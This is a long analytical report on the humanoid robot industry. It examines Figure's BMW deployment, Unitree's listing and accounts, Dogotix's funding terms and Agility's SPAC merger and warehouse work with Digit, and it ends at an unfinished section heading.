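Figure's longest factory job was at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, in 2025. Its second-generation robot, Figure 02, took sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and set them on a fixture for ordinary industrial robots to weld. It had to place each part to within 5 millimetres. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports more than 1,250 hours of running time and more than 90,000 parts loaded.

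The robot loaded three metal parts per cycle, so 90,000 parts took 30,000 cycles, one for each of the 30,000 cars in the title. Its only work on each car was to put those three parts in place. At ten hours a day, five days a week, one robot would take about six months to run for 1,250 hours, so much of the 11-month deployment must have gone into testing and setup.

BMW needed a cycle every 84 seconds, but Figure's totals work out to one every 150 seconds. The robot may have been too slow, or it may have spent much of its running time waiting for the rest of the line, and the published numbers don't show which.

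Figure published its targets but not its actual error rates. It aimed to place all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles, and to have no shift in which a person had to pause or reset the robot. At the average pace, a ten-hour shift has 240 cycles, so a robot with 99% accuracy would still get two or three wrong. Figure describes hardware failures as "minimal" but gives no count, and says the forearm failed most often. It redesigned the wrist electronics for its next model, Figure 03.

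BMW has partly confirmed these claims. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported discrepancies between Adcock's public statements in February about the work and BMW's description of it, and BMW declined to comment on them. BMW has since endorsed the main result. In the company press release *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, Torka says that the robot supported the production of more than 30,000 cars over ten months.

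In 2026, Figure 03 started a different job at the same plant, taking unsorted parts from large containers and placing them in a trolley in the order the assembly line needs them. Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* adds that the robot pulls a heavy cart, stepping and shifting its balance. This is harder than loading sheet metal because the parts are never in the same position. Figure calls the work a "first demonstration", and BMW says that development continues in parallel at the plant and at Figure. Neither company has published how many hours the robot has worked, how many parts it has handled or how many errors it has made.

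Modern Robotics names one other customer, the retail group Catalyst Brands. It also reports Figure's claim in September 2026 that its robots had completed 237 of 420 household trials, or 56%, in 30 homes where they had not trained. That is progress for robots in unfamiliar homes, but a household would not put up with a machine that fails nearly half the time. No one outside Figure has tested its robots in homes.

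Safety is another obstacle there. Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in November 2025, alleging that it fired him after he warned executives that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. Figure says it dismissed him for poor performance, and no court has ruled on the claims.

By early November 2026, Figure had built its 1,000th Figure 03, at a tenth of the cost of the previous model, according to Koetsier. That month, Adcock said in a podcast interview that "well over a thousand" robots were on the company's own campus. Figure therefore probably uses most of its robots itself, for testing or training, rather than supplying them to customers.

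Neura has published even less about its robots at work. Its funding announcement lists many industrial partners but no hours worked, parts handled or error rates for any factory. Amazon has so far agreed only to explore using the robots.

### Paying ahead of the evidence

Investment in humanoid robots rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to about $3 billion in 2025, the latter figure coming from the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society. State of AI had wrongly forecast that investment would trail off as companies struggled to achieve product-market fit, meaning a product that enough customers want and keep paying for. It was reasonable to expect investors to lose patience, given how little they had to go on.

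If both totals include Figure's rounds in full, investment without them still rose from about $0.7 billion to about $2 billion, so the forecast would have been wrong even if Figure had raised nothing. The totals don't really support State of AI's claim that Figure "carries most of the story".

Its authors now think they were wrong about what investors were buying. They had rightly expected customers to be scarce, but investors were paying for the chance that foundation models would turn robots into a platform for all kinds of physical work. Even a small chance of that can support a very high price. If Figure has a 4% chance of becoming a trillion-dollar company and is otherwise worth nothing, its expected value is $40 billion, before allowing for the years of waiting and the shares it will have to sell along the way. An investor could therefore pay the 2025 price and still believe that Figure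 will almost certainly fail.

The best argument for investing early is that a company can't find out whether a robot works in 10,000 kitchens until it has built the robots and collected the data, and customers won't pay for either in advance. State of AI accepts that early finance is sometimes the only way to build an industry that needs factories, data collection and years of integration work. Without investors willing to fund it before it had customers, Figure would not have had a robot to send to BMW.

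But the same arithmetic can support almost any price. With a 1% chance of success, Figure would be worth $10 billion, and investors can't tell from three pieces of metal per car and a 56% success rate in homes whether the chance is 1% or 4%. State of AI also says it underestimated "narrative gravity", the pull of a good story about AI, which could raise the price even if the odds stayed the same.

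Milestone payments like Neura's are a compromise between the two positions, though they protect investors only if the milestones measure the right things. State of AI would now look at whether customers renew, how much they use the robots, how often people have to intervene, and what maintenance and integration cost. Figure's work at BMW provides little of this evidence. BMW invited the company back, but for a different task, and Figure retired the robots that had been loading sheet metal.

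Figure will probably need more money before it can provide much more evidence. It plans to spend over $1 billion on data and computing in the year from August 2026, and it also has to pay Nscale at least $3.5 billion for computing, probably over several years. Together, these amounts are more than twice the cash Adcock reported in November. He hopes Figure's robots will be able to do several hours of chores in any home by about May 2027. The first of Nscale's computers are due in the second half of 2027.

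## Unitree and Dogotix: money and customers in China

Unitree, a robot maker in Hangzhou, shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025 and made a profit. Figure, by comparison, had built about a thousand of its latest robots by November 2026 and kept most of them. Chinese companies received about two-thirds of the venture money invested in humanoids in 2026 up to July. Unitree's sales help explain why, although that total excludes the money Unitree itself raised through a stock market listing. Five days after the listing, Dogotix, the robot unit of the Chinese carmaker XPeng, announced a private funding round of more than $900 million, while commercial deliveries of its humanoid were still months away.

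### Unitree's accounts

Wang Xingxing founded Unitree in 2016 and began with four-legged robots, which were easier to design and sell than humanoids, according to TechNode (2026). The company added a humanoid in 2023. It had to publish a prospectus to list its shares, so outsiders know far more about its business than about Figure's or Neura's. The table combines prospectus figures from China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* and 张's *宇树科技73天过会 人形机器人第一股将至* (2026).

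| Million yuan | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 159 | 393 | 1,699 |
| of which four-legged robots | 119 | 231 | 698 |
| of which humanoids | 3 | 107 | 868 |
| Net profit | −11 | 95 | 278 |

Unitree's revenue more than quadrupled in 2025, to about $250 million, and humanoids accounted for nearly 60% of the increase. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose from 44% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, according to China Daily.

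Over the same period, the average price of a Unitree humanoid fell from 593,400 yuan to 167,600 yuan (about $25,000), according to eWeek's *Humanoid Robots Go Public*. Margins usually shrink when prices fall that fast. Unitree attributes its margins to making more than 90% of its core components itself. But the fall in average price overstates how much cheaper the robots became, because in 2024 Unitree introduced a smaller model, the G1, which later made up most of its humanoid shipments.

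Unitree's 2025 profit was much higher with one-off items excluded, at 591 million yuan. Most of the difference seems to come from a large charge for share-based payments, which *宇树科技发布第三季度报告* (高, 2026) mentions as a reason 2025 profits looked low. These payments use no cash, so the higher figure is probably the better guide to what the business earns from selling robots.

### Who buys the robots

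In the first nine months of 2025, 73.6% of Unitree's humanoid revenue came from research and education, 17.4% from commercial uses such as demonstrations and displays, and only 9% from industry. Hernández Dalas (2026), in *Unitree IPO shows a real hardware business*, takes these shares from Unitree's answers to the stock exchange. If the industrial share was the same for the whole year, industrial revenue was about 78 million yuan ($12 million), or fewer than 500 robots at the average price.

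University researchers can test their own software on a humanoid that can't yet do a useful job, as long as it has a sturdy body and good motors. This let Unitree earn money from humanoids before anyone had made them good at manipulation. For the same reason, the sales are weak evidence that humanoids can do useful work. Labs are also a limited market compared with the factories and homes that investors hope for.

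Unitree's four-legged robots have more industrial customers. State Grid, PetroChina and the steelmaker Baowu use them to inspect dangerous places such as substations, chemical parks and underground coal mines, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone*.

About 44% of Unitree's revenue in 2025 came from outside China, including 18% from the United States. Gordon (2026) reports in *Unitree, famous for its dancing robots, surges by 460%* that the US government banned foreign-made robots on national security grounds in late July 2026, but exempted models already sold there. A Morningstar analyst whom Gordon quotes thinks the ban could noticeably slow Unitree's growth and might also deprive it of useful feedback from American customers.

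### The listing of 19 August

Unitree sold 40.4 million new shares, a tenth of the company, at 150.80 yuan each. It raised 6.1 billion yuan ($905 million), above its target of 4.2 billion, according to Caixin's *Chinese Robot-Maker Unitree Soars 629% in Shanghai Debut* (2026). The shares began trading on 19 August 2026 on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies. They opened at 1,100 yuan and closed at about 845 yuan, more than 460% above the offer price.

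Multiplying each price by Unitree's 404.5 million shares gives the value of the whole company, which the last column compares with its 2025 revenue.

| Moment | Share price (yuan) | Company value (billion yuan) | Multiple of 2025 revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer | 150.80 | 61 | 36 |
| 19 August, opening | 1,100 | 445 | 262 |
| 19 August, close | about 845 | 342 | 201 |
| 29 October, midday | 666 | 269 | 159 |
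| 23 November, close | 708 | 286 | 169 |

Gordon says Unitree was worth $66 billion after its first day of trading, but that value matches the opening price. At the close, the company was worth about $51 billion, still more than Figure's $39 billion.

The low offer price accounted for part of the first-day jump. Gordon explains that Chinese regulators try to hold down the price of new listings to protect small investors, so big first-day gains are common. Three weeks earlier, shares in the memory chip maker CXMT rose 460% on their first day. The bidding process also keeps offer prices down, because institutions bid for shares before the sale and the highest-priced bids are thrown out. A fund that thought Unitree was worth 800 yuan a share therefore had a good reason to bid less. After those exclusions, institutions still asked for about 2,760 times as many shares as Unitree had initially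 set aside for them.

But a low offer price doesn't justify a valuation of 200 times revenue. Even on the higher profit figure, the first closing price valued Unitree at nearly 580 times its 2025 earnings. As with Figure's private round, buyers of a small part of the company set the price for all of it.

Unitree's share price has swung widely since its debut. Within days it had fallen 44% from its peak (Le Fil Robotique, *Dogotix, filiale humanoïde de XPeng Motors, lève 900 millions de dollars*, 2026). It was 666 yuan on 29 October (Yicai Global, *Unitree Drops as Profit Shrinks 17%, R&D Expenses Surge 250%*, 2026) and briefly reached 809 yuan on 10 November (Gasgoo, *Unitree Stock Extends Rebound, Briefly Touching 809 Yuan*, 2026). On 23 November it rose by the daily limit of 20% to 708 yuan (Zhang, *Unitree Robotics shares surge 20% as humanoid robot companies rally*, 2026), so it must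 have dropped to about 590 yuan before then. That one-day rise added about 48 billion yuan to Unitree's value, or 28 times its 2025 revenue.

### Growth since the listing

Unitree's revenue grew by 333% in 2025. For the first half of 2026, the company forecast growth of only 36% to 45%, according to Global Times' *Unitree Robotics kicks off STAR market IPO pricing* (2026). Actual revenue for that period was 1.15 billion yuan, up 48.5% from a year earlier. Growth then rose to 70% in the third quarter, when revenue reached 665 million yuan, according to TechNode's *Unitree’s first post-IPO report shows quarterly revenue growth of nearly 70%* (2026). The American ban began just after the start of that quarter, so it has not yet visibly hurt total sales.

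If revenue also grows by 70% in the fourth quarter, Unitree will finish 2026 with about 2.7 billion yuan, 60% more than in 2025. The share price on 23 November would then value the company at about 105 times the year's revenue. If revenue kept growing by 60% a year and the market value stayed the same, the multiple would fall to ten in about 2031, which is still expensive by most standards.

Unitree's profit fell by 17% in the third quarter, to 113 million yuan, because the company spent much more on research. *宇树上市后首份季报* (杨, 2026) puts research spending at 127 million yuan, 3.5 times as much as a year earlier. That increase of about 90 million yuan was nearly four times the fall in profit, so the drop doesn't show that the robots had become less profitable.

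Unitree's humanoids seem to be getting cheaper. The research firm Counterpoint estimates that Unitree shipped more than 7,000 of them in the first half of 2026. Even if humanoids had brought in all of the company's revenue in that period, their average price would have been below 165,000 yuan. If four-legged robots sold at the same rate as in 2025, the average humanoid sold for about 115,000 yuan ($17,000), nearly a third less than the average in the prospectus.

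### Dogotix and the missing $400 million

XPeng announced on 24 August that Dogotix would raise about $900 million at a pre-money valuation of $5 billion and a post-money valuation of $6.3 billion. Adding the new money to the pre-money valuation gives only $5.9 billion.

XPeng's *Discloseable Transaction and Connected Transaction* (2026), a filing to the Hong Kong stock exchange, explains the gap. Investors paid about $2.03 a share, which values the 2.47 billion shares that existed before the round at $5 billion. Dogotix will also issue up to 219 million new shares for staff, and XPeng counts them in the post-money valuation but not in the pre-money one. At $2.03 each, they add $444 million to the post-money figure, but Dogotix has not raised that money. By the usual definition of a post-money valuation, the company was worth $5.9 billion.

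XPeng calls the round the largest single private financing in Chinese embodied AI, in its XPeng (2026) results for the second quarter. But a third of the money came from inside the group:

| Source of money | Amount |
|---|---|
| IDG Capital, an investment firm that led the round | $300 million |
| Alibaba | $100 million |
| Tencent | $100 million |
| Gaorong Ventures | $100 million |
| XPeng itself | $200 million |
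| He Xiaopeng, XPeng's chief executive | $80 million |
| Brian Gu, XPeng's co-president | $20 million |

Outside investors paid $600 million for about 10% of Dogotix, or 9.5% once the staff shares are issued. If Dealroom counted the full $900 million, this round made up more than a quarter of the increase in its humanoid funding total after 22 July.

The outside investors can also require Dogotix or XPeng to buy back their shares if Dogotix doesn't list within seven years. The price would be what they paid plus 8% interest a year, or 120% of what they paid if that is higher. After seven years, they would be owed just over $1 billion for their $600 million. They can lose money only if Dogotix fails and XPeng can't or won't pay, so their investment is partly a loan to XPeng. XPeng's shares in Dogotix are mostly ordinary ones without this right, so they are probably worth less than $2.03 each,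 and the whole company less than $5.9 billion.

He and Gu paid a token $123.35 for the right to buy another $500 million of shares at the same price at any time until just before Dogotix lists. If the shares double by then, the two men can make $500 million on that right alone. XPeng argues in the filing that this is fair because their ordinary shares lack the investors' protections and because both men promised not to compete with Dogotix.

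The money was also due to arrive in stages. When the deal was announced, none of the conditions for completing it had been met. IDG was to pay its second instalment between late November 2026 and late February 2027, after getting any Chinese approvals it needed to invest abroad. So even a correct total of announced rounds at the end of November probably included Dogotix money that investors had not yet paid.

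### What Dogotix makes

Dogotix's main product is IRON, a humanoid for shops and industrial campuses. Dogotix also develops four-legged and tracked robots for homes, logistics, inspection and security. Le Fil Robotique reports that XPeng wants to produce 1,000 IRON robots a month by the end of 2026 and start commercial deliveries in 2027. EVMagz describes an earlier roadmap, under which XPeng would make the first deliveries in the last quarter of 2026, put robots in its own Chinese shops in early 2027, and start selling them abroad in the second quarter of that year.

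These robots' first regular workplace will therefore probably be the shops of XPeng, their maker's parent company. XPeng can learn a lot from running them there, but little about whether other retailers would pay for them.

Dogotix lost 87 million yuan in 2024 and 369 million ($55 million) in 2025, according to XPeng's unaudited figures. To support the $5 billion valuation, XPeng's managers compared Dogotix with humanoid makers listed on exchanges such as those in New York and Hong Kong. This is a normal way to value a business without profits, but it also means that private robot makers can charge more for their shares when investors become more excited about listed ones, even without selling more robots.

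Still, unlike most startups, the carmaker XPeng already has factories, suppliers and shops, develops its own AI chips, and trains models for driving. If success in humanoids depends more on cheap mass production than on new inventions, Dogotix could catch up with Unitree quickly.

### How many robots China ships

Stanciuc's *China now builds almost every humanoid robot shipped worldwide* (2026) reports Morgan Stanley's estimate that companies shipped 13,000 to 16,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025, about 90% of them Chinese. Every count for the first half of 2026 alone is higher than that range, but the highest is about twice the lowest. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives three of the counts, Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) gives the one from the research firm IDC, and the Beijing Municipal Government's *2026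 World Robot Conference Concludes* (2026) gives the highest.

| Count for January to June 2026 | Humanoids shipped | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | World |
| Counterpoint Research | over 22,000 | World |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 | World |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance, a Chinese industry group | over 30,000 | Chinese makers |
| Report released at the World Robot Conference in Beijing | over 40,000 | China |

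Different definitions probably explain some of this. Unitree excludes two-armed wheeled robots from its total of 5,500, while other makers sell mostly such robots. In addition, the two highest figures come from an industry group and an industry conference, which have an interest in a large total.

Koetsier puts China's share of the world total at 95%, while TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) gives 77.9%, though both cite IDC. Most likely, Chinese companies made 95% of the robots and buyers in China received 77.9%. If so, Chinese makers exported about 4,000 humanoids in six months.

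*Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%* (杨, 2026) reports that the Shanghai company Agibot shipped about 9,700 humanoids in the first half of 2026, or 43% of the world total, and Unitree shipped 31%. The industry shipped another 16,000 in the third quarter, about 45% more than its quarterly average in the first half. That brought the year's total to more than 38,000, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). Agibot's share fell to 28.8% as competitors grew, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*.

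### What buyers use them for

By Counterpoint's count, more than 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research, education and data collection. Another 19% went to guiding visitors and shoppers, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to logistics. The manufacturing and logistics shares together come to about 4,000 robots.

HSBC's analyst Helen Fang divides Chinese demand very differently, estimating that factories account for about half, public and private programmes for 30%, and shows and demonstrations for the remaining fifth. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) reports this split and adds that Fang bases her estimate of 2026 shipments on visits to suppliers. Suppliers know what customers have ordered or plan to order, which may include many factory robots not yet delivered. A robot that records data in a factory might also count as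 a factory robot for HSBC but a data-collection robot for Counterpoint.

For robots already shipped, Counterpoint's split seems closer to the truth. It fits Unitree's own figure of 9% for industry and Caixin's judgement in *宇树发布上市后首份财报 营收增速放缓、利润下降* (2026) that robots are still used mainly for shows and research, and not yet on a large scale in production. According to Nexithon Technologies, Alex Zhou, founder of the Chinese company LinkerBot, estimates that buyers installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025 but that only a few thousand at most were really working.

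Some robots are doing real work, though. Galbot, a Beijing company, says its robots pick medicines in nearly 100 pharmacies, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). Agibot has put robots on production lines for electronics and car parts. In an eight-hour trial that Nexithon Technologies describes, a PIABOT robot completed 2,283 tasks without an error and cut the time for one step in making seat-belt parts from 18 seconds to 12.9. That is impressive, but the robot repeated a single task for one shift, which is far from the general-purpose work that investors assume in their valuations.

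Parks, shops and other public places accounted for most of the third-quarter increase in Counterpoint's data. A robot that greets visitors can be worth its price while it is still a novelty, so whether operators buy more next year will depend partly on whether visitors still stop to look.

### Why investors put their money in China

Chinese robot makers can buy most of their parts nearby. Stanciuc reports that more than half of the 100 most important suppliers of parts such as gears, motors and 3D sensors are Chinese, so local companies can build and redesign robots faster and more cheaply than competitors who import the same parts. A company that ships thousands of robots also learns about faults that one with a few dozen prototypes may never see.

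A fund that buys into a young Chinese robot maker can also reasonably hope to sell its shares within a few years, perhaps at a price like Unitree's, even if the robots are not yet doing much useful work. The Shanghai exchange accepted Unitree's listing application on 20 March 2026, and its listing committee approved it on 1 June, a record 73 days later. By late August, another 46 robotics-related companies were waiting to list in Hong Kong, according to Xinhua. American investors had no comparable listing until Agility went public in November, and Agility had reported only $174,362 in revenue for the first half of the year.

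The Chinese state makes investing in robot companies less risky. State-backed funds own shares in Unitree. A national fund for small and medium-sized companies invested in AI² Robotics, and ICBC Capital and funds affiliated with the state-owned telecoms company China Unicom joined the funding round of more than $200 million that ROBOTERA (2026) announced in May. The national plan for 2026 to 2030 names embodied AI as an industry of the future and calls for ways to increase funding and share risks in such industries. If public funds absorb some of the losses, private investors can back companies they would otherwise consider too risky.

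The state also creates demand. State-owned companies bought many of Unitree's inspection robots, and some of these companies are starting to try humanoids. Nexithon Technologies reports that the industry ministry and the agency that supervises state-owned companies want China to be able to deploy humanoids on a scale of 10,000 by the end of 2026. A target like this can get robots into factories, where engineers will find out what the robots do badly. It can also lead managers to buy robots they don't need, and shipment figures count both kinds of purchase alike.

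Public data-collection centres also add to demand. Their workers teleoperate humanoids through everyday and industrial tasks, repeating each one many times to record action data. The centres resemble Neura's gyms, except that public money funds much of the work. The Chinese maker Leju, which shipped 650 humanoids in the first half of 2026, has robots in many of these centres around the country. Counterpoint groups data collection with research and education, so its figures don't show how many robots the centres bought.

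The centres could give Chinese companies large amounts of data recorded on real robots, which is hard to buy elsewhere. But the recordings will be less useful if they all show the same few tasks in the same halls, or if the next model has different hands from the robot that recorded them. The centres' robot purchases also make demand look stronger than it is. A centre buys humanoids to help make later models good enough for other customers to want, and if that doesn't work, it has no reason to buy more.

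### The warning of a bubble

In November 2025, China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, warned that a bubble might be forming in the humanoid industry. Its spokeswoman, Li Chao, said China had more than 150 humanoid makers and needed to stop very similar robots from flooding the market and crowding out research.

The warning did not deter investors, and it doesn't seem to have reduced the number of makers much either. Xinhua still counted more than 140 in August. This is not very surprising, since other parts of the government were offering funds, buying robots and setting deployment targets at the same time. A city or province that wants its own robot champion has little reason to let a local company fail just because the country has too many.

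HSBC analysts made a related argument in July 2026, writing that the surge in shipments "could be illusionary" and was unlikely to last another one to two years unless the robots' AI models improved significantly. Unitree's 70% growth in the third quarter is consistent with their forecast, because the forecast covers a longer period and many of the new buyers still wanted robots for show.

Unitree is profitable and its sales are still growing fast, so it is hard to dismiss the whole boom as a bubble. Its valuation of 286 billion yuan is harder to justify, because labs and entertainment venues could keep the company profitable for years without ever making it worth that much. Shareholders are therefore relying on Unitree to sell robots that can do ordinary jobs.

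### Wang Xingxing on models and data

Wang thinks their AI models are the main thing holding such robots back. At the World Robot Conference in August 2025, he said that the industry was paying too much attention to data and that the models were the bigger problem, because their designs were not good or uniform enough. He was particularly sceptical of vision-language-action models and more hopeful about world-action models that start by generating a video of the task.

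Wang's view is closer to the usual complaint about missing data than it sounds, because how much data a robot needs depends on how well its model learns. A person can copy a new way of folding a towel after seeing it once or twice, while Hugging Face's robot needed more than a thousand carefully selected demonstrations. An engineer could correctly describe that gap as a shortage of demonstrations or as a poor model, but the two descriptions lead to different next steps. If Wang is right, a company that records another million hours of data to train today's models will waste much of its money.

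Unitree's experience gives him some reason to think so. Its robots run and jump well because engineers found training methods that work in simulation, without huge collections of recordings from real robots. But manipulation is much harder to simulate, so the same approach may not work for it. Wang also has an interest in the answer, because his company is strongest in motors and mechanics, and most of its humanoid customers are researchers who buy robots to develop better models.

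His spending plans fit what he says. Unitree originally planned to raise 4.2 billion yuan and assigned about 2.0 billion of it to research on models, almost twice as much as to research on robot bodies. That doesn't settle the argument, because the cost of developing a model can include recording its training data.

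## Agility Robotics: what public filings show about humanoids at work

Agility Robotics, a company in Salem, Oregon, makes Digit, a two-legged robot that carries plastic bins around warehouses and factories. It listed on Nasdaq in November 2026 by merging with a shell company. The listing required it to file its accounts, prices and sales plans with the US securities regulator, which Figure and other private American makers have not had to do. Unitree has also published accounts and reported a profit, but it earns most of its humanoid revenue from researchers, whereas Agility's customers want a robot to do a job.

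### From $620 million to $465 million

In June 2026, Agility agreed to merge with Churchill Capital Corp XI, a shell company that the financier Michael Klein had set up. The deal valued Agility at $2.5 billion pre-money, according to The Next Web's *Agility Robotics is reportedly going public via a $2.5B SPAC deal* (2026). That was about a sixteenth of Figure's valuation. The companies expected to raise more than $620 million but had raised about $465 million by the time of the listing.

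| Source of money | Expected in June | Raised by November |
|---|---|---|
| Cash in Churchill's trust account | about $420 million | about $164 million |
| Private sale of new shares at $10 each, led by Foxconn | about $200 million | about $201 million |
| Equity funding after the merger announcement | none | $100 million |
| Total | more than $620 million | about $465 million |

The June total depended on no Churchill shareholder asking for their money back, as Quartz (2026) pointed out. Shareholders redeemed $261.8 million, according to Radar Digital's *Agility Robotics approves merger and prepares Nasdaq debut* (2026). That was about 61% of the money in the trust. Without the extra $100 million it had since found, Agility would have raised about 40% less than it announced.

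More than 84% of the votes cast at Churchill's meeting on 2 November favoured the merger, according to the company statement quoted by Turoczy (2026) in *Agility SPAC merger approved, with Nasdaq trading expected November 5, 2026*. The vote is compatible with the redemptions, because a shareholder can vote for a merger and still take the cash. Many funds buy shares in shell companies mainly because they can get their money back with interest, and they redeem whatever the target is. So the redemptions are only weak evidence that investors disliked Agility.

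The shares opened at $11.26 on 5 November, 13% above the deal price of $10 (Rojas, 2026, *Agility Robotics becomes first public pure-play humanoid robot maker*). If all the new money bought shares at $10, the opening price valued Agility at roughly $3.3 billion, not counting any shares that went to Churchill's founders. Agility's earlier shareholders can't sell until early May 2027, 180 days after the merger. Until then, buyers of a small part of the company set the price for all of it, as with Unitree.

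GeekWire reports that Agility had raised more than $390 million in equity from its founding in 2015 to June 2026, so the listing and related financing brought in more than all its earlier rounds combined. Agility used about $100 million in cash in 2025. At that rate the new money would last more than four years, but the company plans to spend much of it on expanding production.

### Sales and losses

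Agility had $1.8 million in net sales in 2025 and an operating loss of $140 million. *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026) takes these figures from the company's merger filing, which also lists operating expenses of $111 million, up from $71 million in 2024. The loss implies about $31 million in other costs, probably mostly for building and supporting robots. If so, Agility spent about $17 on its robots for every dollar that customers paid for them.

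Agility plans to rent out its next model, Digit v5, for about $8,500 a month. At that price, its 2025 sales would equal a year's rent on about 18 robots, or two for each of the nine customer sites where it says it has deployed Digit.

Sales may be low partly because some customers are waiting for the new model. Amazon invested in Agility in 2022 and has completed several trials of Digit. When GeekWire asked in June whether Amazon was still an active customer, an Agility spokesperson said the company looked forward to working with Amazon again after launching its next robot.

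The $2.5 billion valuation was about 1,400 times Agility's 2025 revenue. Unitree ended its first day of trading at 201 times revenue, which already looked hard to justify. To support the price, Agility's filing sets out a plan to deploy around 800 Digit v5 robots in 2027, 7,000 by 2030 and up to 25,000 by 2035. At the planned rent, 25,000 robots would bring in $2.55 billion a year, so the valuation is roughly one year of the revenue Agility hopes for in 2035. Agility's Salem factory is designed to make up to 10,000 robots a year, far more than the company needs for now, so its problem is finding enough paying customers.

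### Moving totes in Georgia

Agility's best-known customer is GXO Logistics, which runs warehouses for other companies and employs about 150,000 people. GXO began testing Digit at a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, in late 2023. In June 2024, the two companies signed a multi-year robots-as-a-service contract, under which GXO pays to use the robots instead of buying them. GXO calls this the first formal commercial use of humanoid robots, according to EconoTimes' *GXO Plans Humanoid Robot Rollout at Two More U.S. Sites in 2027* (2026).

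Digit's job in Georgia is to move plastic warehouse bins, called totes, to conveyors. It walks up to a tote, grips it between its two arms, carries it to the conveyor and goes back for another. Other automated equipment keeps running while it works. Digit is about 5 feet 9 inches tall (175 cm), lifts up to 35 pounds (16 kg) and can work up to 20 hours a day, according to GeekWire.

Moving totes is much easier than folding a towel. A tote is rigid and always has the same shape, and Digit doesn't have to touch anything inside it. If Digit sets a tote down a centimetre off, the conveyor will usually still carry it away. Digit can therefore do this job without the fine manipulation that requires so much training data.

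By October 2026, Digit had moved more than 100,000 totes in Georgia. That averages about 120 a day over the 28 months since GXO signed the contract. One robot moving a tote every minute would move 120 in two hours. The actual average may be higher, because companies tend to repeat a round number long after they have passed it.

Agility also reports more than 65,000 hours of operation. That total covers all its customers, not just GXO, according to EconoTimes' *Agility Robotics Starts Nasdaq Trading After $465 Million Raise* (2026). Nine robots working 20 hours a day would reach 65,000 hours in a year. Agility gave the same figure in June and November, so either the robots worked very little in between or the company didn't update the number.

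The published figures for Georgia omit the three measures a warehouse manager would most want: the number of totes each robot moves per hour, its uptime (the share of scheduled hours in which it actually works), and how often a person has to step in. A robot that needs help several times a shift can take up much of the labour it was supposed to save. Dividing 100,000 totes by 65,000 hours gives 1.5 an hour, but this is not a meaningful rate because most of those hours may come from other sites.

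GXO was satisfied enough to order more Digits. It plans to start using them in early 2027 for online orders and routine carrying at warehouses in Statesville, North Carolina, and Lebanon, Tennessee. Both sites will probably start with the current model and move to the next one later. The companies haven't disclosed how many robots they plan to use there, what GXO will pay, or how much it expects to save.

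### Why Digit works apart from people

When something goes wrong with an ordinary industrial arm, a safety system cuts the power and brakes hold the arm still. A two-legged robot needs its motors running to stay upright, so cutting the power makes a heavy machine fall over, possibly onto the person the safety system was meant to protect. But if the power stays on, a faulty robot can keep moving. The simplest solution is to keep people out of the robot's reach, with a barrier or with sensors that stop its work when someone approaches.

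Keeping humanoids separate from workers removes much of the reason for building them, which is to avoid rebuilding the workplace. A warehouse that has to fence off an area for Digit could instead install a conveyor or a fixed arm there, which is usually cheaper and more reliable.

Rojas describes Digit as a robot designed to work without a safety cage, while GeekWire presents barrier-free work as a goal for Digit v5. GeekWire's account is more likely to be right, because Agility's spokesperson said that v5 "will be the first cooperatively safe humanoid", which suggests that the current model can't yet work safely among people. As part of the same effort, Agility was also the first company to adopt Halos, Nvidia's safety system for robots.

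The established safety rules for industrial robots were not written for machines that fall over when they lose power. In 2025, the International Organization for Standardization began work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that must actively keep their balance. One difficulty is defining a safe stop. The robot could, for example, kneel under its own power before switching off, but then the standard has to cover faults in the legs. Without an agreed standard, each robot maker has to convince each customer's safety staff with its own tests, which makes large orders slower and riskier.

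### The order for 1,000 robots

Agility says it has more than $300 million in multi-year orders for Digit v5. According to GeekWire, the June filings show that all of this comes from one three-year contract for 1,000 robots, and that the money depends on Agility reaching certain milestones and the robots meeting agreed specifications. Agility expects the first customers to receive Digit v5 in the first half of 2027, so no customer has yet used it at work.

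Dividing $300 million by 1,000 robots and three years gives $100,000 per robot per year. This is close to Agility's planned rent of $102,000, so the order looks at first like a rental contract. But the filing also gives a purchase price, and the two options cost almost the same over three years:

| | Renting | Buying |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | $25,000 deployment fee | $200,000, plus a $20,000 deployment fee |
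| Each year | about $102,000 | about $36,000 for software and maintenance |
| 1,000 robots for three years | about $331 million | about $328 million |
| One robot for five years | $535,000 | $400,000 |

Either option would fit an order of "more than $300 million". Both totals also assume that the customer gets all 1,000 robots on the first day. If Agility delivered them evenly over the three years, each would work for an average of 18 months within the contract, and renting them would bring in only about $178 million. To reach $300 million, the customer would have to buy most of the robots, pay more than the planned rent, or commit to renting them for longer.

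The customer's name is not public. It could be one of Agility's shareholders, which include Amazon, Foxconn and the parts maker Schaeffler, according to Robotics 24/7's *Agility Robotics goes public, merges with Churchill Capital Corp XI*. In accounting terms, a shareholder with close enough ties to Agility would be a "related party". As with Neura's investors, an order from a shareholder would be weaker evidence of demand than one from an unconnected customer. A shareholder would also have had an extra reason to sign at that time, because a large order helps sell a merger to investors.

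Agility would depend heavily on one company even if the order came from an outsider. The contract is worth about 170 times Agility's 2025 sales, and the plan for 800 robots in 2027 would be very hard to meet without it.

### When a Digit would pay for itself

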